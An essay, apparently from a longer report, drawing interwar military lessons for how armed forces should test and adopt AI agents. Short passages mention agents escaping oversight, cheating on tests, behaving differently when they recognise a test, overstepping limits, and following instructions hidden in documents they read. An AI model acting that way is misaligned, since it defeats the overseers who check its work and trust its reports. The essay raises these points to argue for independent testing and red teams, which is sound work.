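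Epoch AI's test is a limited guide for armed forces. It covers the work of one small research group, and that group's staff decide what counts as good enough. A headquarters might accept a rough summary of ship movements that Epoch AI would send back, and might hold a list of targets to a stricter standard than Epoch AI's. But any headquarters could copy the method with its own tasks and standard, if it had people willing to grade the results.

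Progress against such a standard can be sudden. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so by October Epoch AI had dropped chart-making from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. In February, a senior researcher there had tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task he gave it. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. A buyer planning two years ahead has to allow for AI either becoming able to do a task in that time or still failing at it, and neither the time horizon nor Epoch AI's average score shows which tasks AI will be able to do next.

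## Which interwar lessons carry over to AI agents?

A buyer who can't tell which tasks the next AI model will do well faces much the same problem as an admiral choosing aircraft carriers in 1927. Several writers on military technology have looked to the interwar years for advice. The Pentagon did the same in the 1990s for a different technology, so there is a record of how well such advice works.

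### Who has made the comparison

*How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (Daniels, 2023) makes the most direct comparison with AI, drawing three lessons from the US Navy's carriers. The Navy planned for a specific opponent in a specific ocean, and Daniels thinks the Pentagon should likewise test AI against China. Moffett won over the Navy's leaders by giving aviators careers inside the service and by using experimental results. Luck also mattered, since the attack on Pearl Harbor removed the battleships that carriers had to displace. Daniels adds that war games will mislead players if the games assume AI performs consistently.

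His argument is weaker when he contrasts the seven carriers Japan produced in 1942 and 1943 with America's ninety as a sign of how well each navy understood carriers. Japanese shipyards could not have built ninety, whatever the admirals believed.

O'Donnell, a historian with the US Army team that develops combat vehicles, compares interwar tanks with the Army's ground robots. She counts 51 light and 38 medium tank variants that the Army and American industry developed between 1923 and 1943, and recommends the same rapid iteration for robots. But despite all those variants, crews in North Africa still had outmatched light tanks, so her count better supports her other recommendation, that an army should start from a clear tactical problem.

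Singer wrote *Lessons on Defense Strategy from the Interwar Years* with drones and cyberwarfare in mind. Britain built more than 700 Gloster Gladiators, a biplane that was advanced in 1934 but soon outclassed by new monoplanes. Britain also pioneered the aircraft carrier but failed to move past its early designs. Singer concludes that a force can lose by clinging to the best of the old technology or by settling too early on the first version of the new. Tom Spahr, a US Army officer, recommends in War Room (2025) that the armed forces run war games with future AI, as the Navy once did with future carriers.

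Others are wary of the fashion for interwar comparisons. Mitchell (2026), in *The Rain in Spain Falls Harder on Ukraine*, notes that NATO's Baltic Defence College devoted its whole 2023 conference to the interwar period. He questions the popular comparison between Ukraine and the Spanish Civil War. A writer in the National Security Journal warns against declaring a new revolution in warfare because of AI, drones and hypersonic missiles.

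### The Pentagon's use of the same history in the 1990s

From the mid-1970s, Soviet officers argued that precision weapons, long-range sensors and computerised command would transform war. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, expected the destructive potential of conventional weapons to rise at least tenfold, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study from the Washington think tank CSBA.

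Andrew Marshall directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that compared American and rival forces over the long term. He asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. In *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), a reprint of his July 1992 assessment, Krepinevich judged that "we may be in the early 1920s" and likened the Gulf War of 1991 to Cambrai. Marshall wrote in the foreword that they chose the interwar years because American military institutions had changed fairly little since then, so he hoped their best performances would hold lessons. He also asked Murray and Millett for the study that became their book on interwar innovation.

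In a May 1994 memo, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall still called the revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture" and proposed ten to twenty years of experiments. The lesson he found most compelling was that the forces that did well early in the Second World War had already worked out their methods, reorganised and trained. He thought a lead in these mattered even more than a lead in technology. Many in Washington were less tentative. The strategist Colin Gray wrote that the idea of revolutionary change had gripped official American thinking since 1993 at the latest.

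The technology largely did what Marshall's office had hoped. The Office of Net Assessment's *Speculative Analysis of RMA Velocity* (2010) judged that precision strike and the military use of information had both been "reasonably successful". American commanders gave new targets after take-off to about 20 per cent of strike sorties in 1991 and to more than 90 per cent in 2003. The time from choosing a target to attacking it fell from days to 12 minutes.

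Accurate bombing did not make up for poor knowledge of the target. In 1991 American bombs landed within ten feet of their aiming points at Iraqi nuclear sites about 80 per cent of the time, but the attacks failed because planners did not understand the nuclear programme well enough to know what to hit.

The forecasts of organisation and timing were less accurate. The services mostly fitted precision weapons to the aircraft and units they already had, and the 2010 study acknowledges that they may not have needed to restructure. An F-16 squadron could drop a guided bomb without reorganising, so not every new technology needs its own equivalent of the panzer division. The study also suggests that the interwar dates misled analysts into expecting such changes to take about twenty years. It dates the start of carrier development to about 1910 and of tank development to 1916, and estimates that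 such changes take thirty to forty years without the pressure of a major war.

Barry Watts found in 2011 that the United States was still the only power able to conduct precision strikes worldwide, although most observers in the 1990s had expected others to match it, CSBA reports. China was by then becoming a serious competitor in the western Pacific, within the 20 to 30 years Marshall had given. American forces spent most of the 2000s fighting insurgents. Krepinevich had predicted that weaker opponents would turn to insurgency, but the interwar cases Marshall's office studied were mainly about great powers.

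It is hard to tell how much the history contributed. The 2010 study attributes much of the speed of adoption to combat since 1991, and American aircraft had dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam long before Marshall approached any historians. *The Office of Net Assessment and U. S. Defense Policy*, a thesis that draws on interviews with former officials, finds that the office had most influence under defence secretaries Harold Brown and Donald Rumsfeld. By April 2025 the Pentagon had decided to close the office, and CNAS (2025), another think tank, urged it to reconsider.

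Conetta (2006), in *We Can See Clearly Now*, objected to how reformers used the interwar record. He argues that once a war has proved an idea right, people forget that the earlier doubts were reasonable and treat the problem as "getting it done" instead of "getting it right". He thinks Germany's advantage came more from its willingness to take risks than from better foresight. If French leaders had listened to a tank enthusiast, it would probably have been Charles de Gaulle, whose proposed divisions had almost twice as many tanks as the panzer divisions of 1940. Conetta thinks those divisions would have been ponderous, inflexible and few. The same objection applies to lessons for AI drawn from the winners of 1940, so each lesson needs testing against the forces that followed it and failed.

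### What is different about AI agents

Private companies lead the development of AI, and Daniels points out that the armed forces are not at its leading edge. The interwar years were similar in some ways. According to the 2010 study, the growing American aviation industry supplied military aircraft with retractable landing gear, stressed metal skins and variable-pitch propellers. When the Air Corps asked manufacturers to expand their factories in 1939 and 1940, they refused until they had signed contracts, which delayed mobilisation by up to a year. But an air force that had bought a bomber could keep it, take it apart and test it for years. A force that rents a commercial model can lose access when the company withdraws the model or, like Anthropic, falls out with the government, and its enemies may be able to buy or download something similar.

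Agents also have many more uses than tanks do. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, describe AI as spreading widely through military and intelligence work. Daniels expects any revolution to come in particular fields, such as intelligence or cyberwarfare. The 2010 study compared information technology with the internal combustion engine, which is a better parallel for agents than the tank or the carrier. An officer in 1920 could sensibly have trusted engines in lorries and distrusted them in tanks, so a single verdict on "the engine" would not have helped him.

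AI models change faster than interwar aircraft and tanks did. The 2010 study estimated that a modern military aircraft takes at least nine years to go from design to series production, while a computer chip can go from design to obsolescence in two to four years. A company may replace an AI model within months. A force is therefore less likely to end up with a large ageing stock like the French army's Renaults, but it has much less time to learn how to use each version.

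Murray thought that perhaps the greatest difference between the interwar years and his own time was that the First World War had already suggested most directions of change, with airborne troops the one possible exception. He suggested that the decades before 1914 might be a closer parallel, because industry was changing armies and whole societies in ways nobody understood. Officers judging agents have some combat evidence from Iran about software that proposes targets, but almost none about agents that run an operation for days with little supervision.

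An agent can act against its users' intent, and of the differences between agents and interwar weapons, this one has the weakest precedent. A tank fails by stopping or by going where its driver steers it. Agents have already escaped human oversight and cheated on tests. An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which a tank cannot do. The closest interwar parallels are people, such as Billy Mitchell, who departed from the plan for the Ostfriesland tests. Outside testers and records that the agent cannot alter could provide a check on agents, as Butt's photographs did on bomber crews' reports.

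### Judge rate and level separately

Captain Johnson described the naval aircraft of 1921 accurately, and Fuller was right about what tanks would become. An assessment of what a weapon can do now and a forecast of what it will become cannot replace each other. Krepinevich adds that current performance can mislead, since new weapons often do worse than established methods in their first tests because they still have technical faults and the units involved have not learned to work together.

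Rates are hard to estimate, though, and people tend to exaggerate their meaning. Hickman (2020), in *The Future of Warfare Will Continue to Be Human*, draws on the political scientist Stephen Biddle to explain why. If something doubles every year, half its height on a chart comes from the final year, whichever year the chart ends. An analyst charting firepower in 1950 would have seen the same steep upturn as one in 2020, and both would have expected a revolution. Hickman also cites Biddle's finding that the technologically superior side won only 8 of 16 wars between 1956 and 1992.

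The argument about curves is sound, but it shows only that a steep chart doesn't prove a revolution is coming. A bomber that doubles its range can still reach new cities. The count of wars is weaker evidence, because the sample is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. Hickman's career illustrates a more useful point, that a technology can improve quickly while the force that uses it barely changes. He trained on a radar designed in the 1960s, and the Air Force was still using it about fifteen years later. Planners therefore need to estimate both rates.

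The rate of improvement is easier to measure for AI than it was for aircraft because new models come out so often. A headquarters could run the same forty staff tasks on four successive models within weeks, if the companies still offered the old ones. It could then report the latest score and the average gain per release separately, each with a range. This proposal is an inference from interwar mistakes, and it can miss sudden jumps. A steady series of scores would not have warned Epoch AI that models would suddenly become good enough to make its charts.

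### Improve operating practice before blaming the machine

Murray credits Reeves with raising the number of aircraft that Langley could operate in simulated combat from 14 to 48 in a year. Friedman describes a smaller gain, but both attribute it to how the crew worked. Broad's tank brigade achieved much better control in 1931 with nearly the same radios as before.

The American torpedo shows where this approach fails. International rules between the wars required submarines to surface and search a merchant ship before sinking it, and Spahr thinks these restrictions kept the Navy from testing its new torpedoes properly. For the first year and a half of the Pacific war, torpedoes kept striking Japanese ships without exploding. Ordnance officers at first blamed the submarine crews, but the torpedoes were faulty and more training would not have fixed them.

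Testers therefore need to limit how long they spend adjusting an agent's setup. The limit can be short, because a programmer can rewrite instructions and tools in hours. An evaluation might give each agent to a small team for two weeks and record its score with the standard setup and with the team's best one. Suppose the agent completes 8 of 40 tasks at first and 22 at the end. The better setup accounts for the 14 additional tasks, and the testers have grounds to suspect that the model is why the other 18 failed. The two-week limit is arbitrary, and a good team might have raised the score further in four.

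New instructions that make an agent more capable may also change how often it oversteps its limits, so the team would have to repeat the safety tests on the improved version, a check that Langley did not need.

### Rehearse with stand-ins and revise the rules from new data

RAF controllers practised interceptions before they had working radar, and German officers practised with dummy tanks made of canvas. Spahr describes exercises in the mid-1920s in which the US Navy flew aircraft from shore bases to represent the larger carrier force it expected to have. These rehearsals were most useful when somebody later replaced the guesses behind them with measurements, as the Naval War College did with its figures for carrier landings.

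A stand-in also reflects its makers' assumptions. Krepinevich warned that people could rig simulations to produce the answers they wanted, and that some had done so. Spahr says the Navy's games exaggerated the battleship's guns and air defences and underrated aircraft and torpedoes. Friedman's evidence is more mixed, because the rules overrated anti-aircraft guns but also rated bombers and torpedoes generously.

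The Pentagon may be poorly placed to correct such errors now. *Midway to Milliseconds*, a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Pentagon's war games as hard to repeat, poorly documented and lacking any measure of effectiveness. The group is campaigning for a new war-gaming centre, so it has reason to emphasise these faults. But Newport needed records and repeated games to revise its rules, and the paper finds the Pentagon short of both.

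A modern equivalent of the simulated radar plot would be an officer, hidden from the staff, who plays a future AI agent. He would supply the plans that a 2028 model might produce, some with deliberate errors. If the organisers planted 20 errors among 400 plans and the staff caught 12, the staff's detection rate would be 60 per cent. At that rate, if a real agent erred in 5 per cent of its plans, the staff would miss errors in about 2 per cent of all plans.

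This is speculative, and it depends on the planted errors resembling real ones. People make different mistakes than AI models do, so the organisers could collect errors from current agents and update the collection with each new release. They could also secretly tell some of the stand-ins to pursue a goal of their own, to see whether the staff noticed.

### Include the opponent's countermeasure

Murray writes that the Air Corps developed its bombing theory against a generic opponent that could not adapt. Its planners modeled the enemy's economy on America's, although Germany's had different strengths and weaknesses. Newport's war games had an opposing player who was trying to win. After the Gulf War, Krepinevich expected other countries to respond to precision weapons with decoys, tunnels, mobile launchers and jamming, and in some cases by acquiring nuclear weapons.

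Testers can include only the countermeasures they can imagine, and if they guess badly, a test may make a good idea look bad or a poor one look good. In 1934 the umpires' estimate of air attacks discredited the Mobile Force, and in 1941 the umpires' rules made anti-tank guns look more effective than they were.

An agent gives its enemies more opportunities than a bomber did. They can hide instructions in the documents it reads. If it runs on a commercial model, they may be able to obtain a similar one and rehearse their attacks in private. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others until somebody fixes the flaw, but a fix can reach every copy quickly, unlike an improvement to armour plate.

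The interwar record suggests that military evaluators should give a separate team access to the agent and a fixed number of hours to break it, then report how much effort the attack took. For the agent that maintains a map of ships, they might report that the map stayed accurate through ten hours of attack and failed after sixty. They should also publish the agent's score without an opponent next to its score under attack. Readers could then see how much the verdict depended on the testers' guess about the enemy, which they could not do with the umpires' verdicts in 1934.

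### Try missions the force does not yet have

In the 1920s the US Marines spent much of their time policing the Caribbean, but their school at Quantico, Virginia, also studied how the failed Allied landing at Gallipoli in 1915 might have gone differently. British staff courses, Murray says, treated Gallipoli as proof that such landings had become impossible. From the mid-1920s to the mid-1930s, Quantico raised the share of its teaching on amphibious operations from 25 to 60 per cent. The Marines had a manual on such landings by 1934. In exercises with the fleet they tried landings by day and night, smoke screens and feints, and by 1940 they mainly lacked equipment and men.

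The French air force also took up a new mission, with much worse results. Conetta describes how it adopted strategic bombing, fought the army over it, and, as ministers changed, went through purges that affected more than half of its officers. It had 4,360 modern aircraft when war came but could not crew or supply many of them. The French, British, Belgians and Dutch together put 1,610 combat aircraft into the battle of 1940, against 3,270 German ones. The Marines explored their new mission through teaching and exercises before committing their whole structure to it. That order seems safer, although the French air force also suffered from political quarrels that had little to do with bombing.

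No force could try every possible use of agents, and companies will not choose well for a force because they concentrate on work that a computer can check. A force could keep a private set of tasks that every current agent fails, such as running a week's resupply of an island base while an enemy jams communications, and try each new model on them in a closed environment. The set could include work that no one has ever done because it would take too many people, such as checking every maintenance record in a fleet every day. Most of these trials would fail, but each failure would be inexpensive.

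### Keep a standing unit and a career path

The British and American armies broke up their early mechanised forces, while the US Navy let aviators rise to command ships. Singer found a similar career problem among drone crews, whose young officers were about 13 per cent less likely than their peers to be promoted to major. He contrasts Moffett, who worked patiently within the Navy, with Mitchell, whose insults made him more enemies than allies.

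But permanent specialists develop a stake in their weapon, as the RAF did in the bomber. Moving them into a separate organisation can also leave the rest of the force short of expertise. According to the 2010 study, almost all the US Army's pilots left when the Air Force became independent in the late 1940s, which affected how quickly the Army adopted helicopters. The study also notes that the Army resisted a separate armoured branch partly because of its experience with the airmen.

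Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the American shortfall in military AI is institutional rather than technological. If he is right, careers matter at least as much as they did for Moffett, but a single AI corps would be hard to design. Agents are useful in supply, intelligence, planning and network defence, so the corps would have to work in every branch. Its members' knowledge of any one model would soon be out of date, and companies could hire the best members away.

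Skill in testing agents should last longer than skill in operating them. People who can write realistic tasks, recognise cheating and grade a staff plan will still be useful when the models have changed. The analogy therefore supports a career for evaluators more strongly than one for operators. Evaluators would spend part of their time in ordinary units. They should work separately from the builders, and their promotion should not depend on how many people adopt the agents they test. Task Force Lexington trains its agents and checks their work itself, which is sensible for a new unit of a dozen people but would give it a stake in the results as it grew. The Pentagon's cuts to its operational test office move away from independent testing.

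### Date each verdict so that it expires

British officials were still using the Air Staff's casualty figure about twenty years after the raids it came from. *Anticipating Contemporary War* (Echevarria, 2011) quotes Michael Howard, who said in 1974 that he was tempted to say that whatever doctrine the armed forces were working on was wrong, and that what mattered was "their capacity to get it right quickly" when the time came. Putting an expiry date on a judgment like this forces somebody to check it again before a war tests it.

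Repeated testing can also hold back a weapon that works. JSTARS, an American radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, took 27 years to field. It succeeded in the Gulf War, but the testing bureaucracy then pulled it back for more tests. Crews and staffs also need methods to stay the same long enough to learn them. In Newport's war games, the opponent and the campaign stayed much the same while the performance figures changed. This suggests keeping the tasks and the standard for agents fixed for several years and letting only the verdicts expire.

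The expiry conditions that Richard and colleagues recommend suit a finding that an agent is fit for a job, but a finding that agents cannot do a job should lapse whenever a clearly better model or setup appears. When Damchik gave his verdict on automated intelligence analysis, for example, he could have listed the models his staff had tried, the tasks those models had failed and the score that would change his mind.

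Testers who are short of staff would reasonably recheck the favourable verdicts first, since units already depend on them. But the unfavourable verdicts take little work to recheck, because the tasks and the grading standard already exist, and they can do harm if they stand too long, as the French infantry's 1932 verdict on tanks did.
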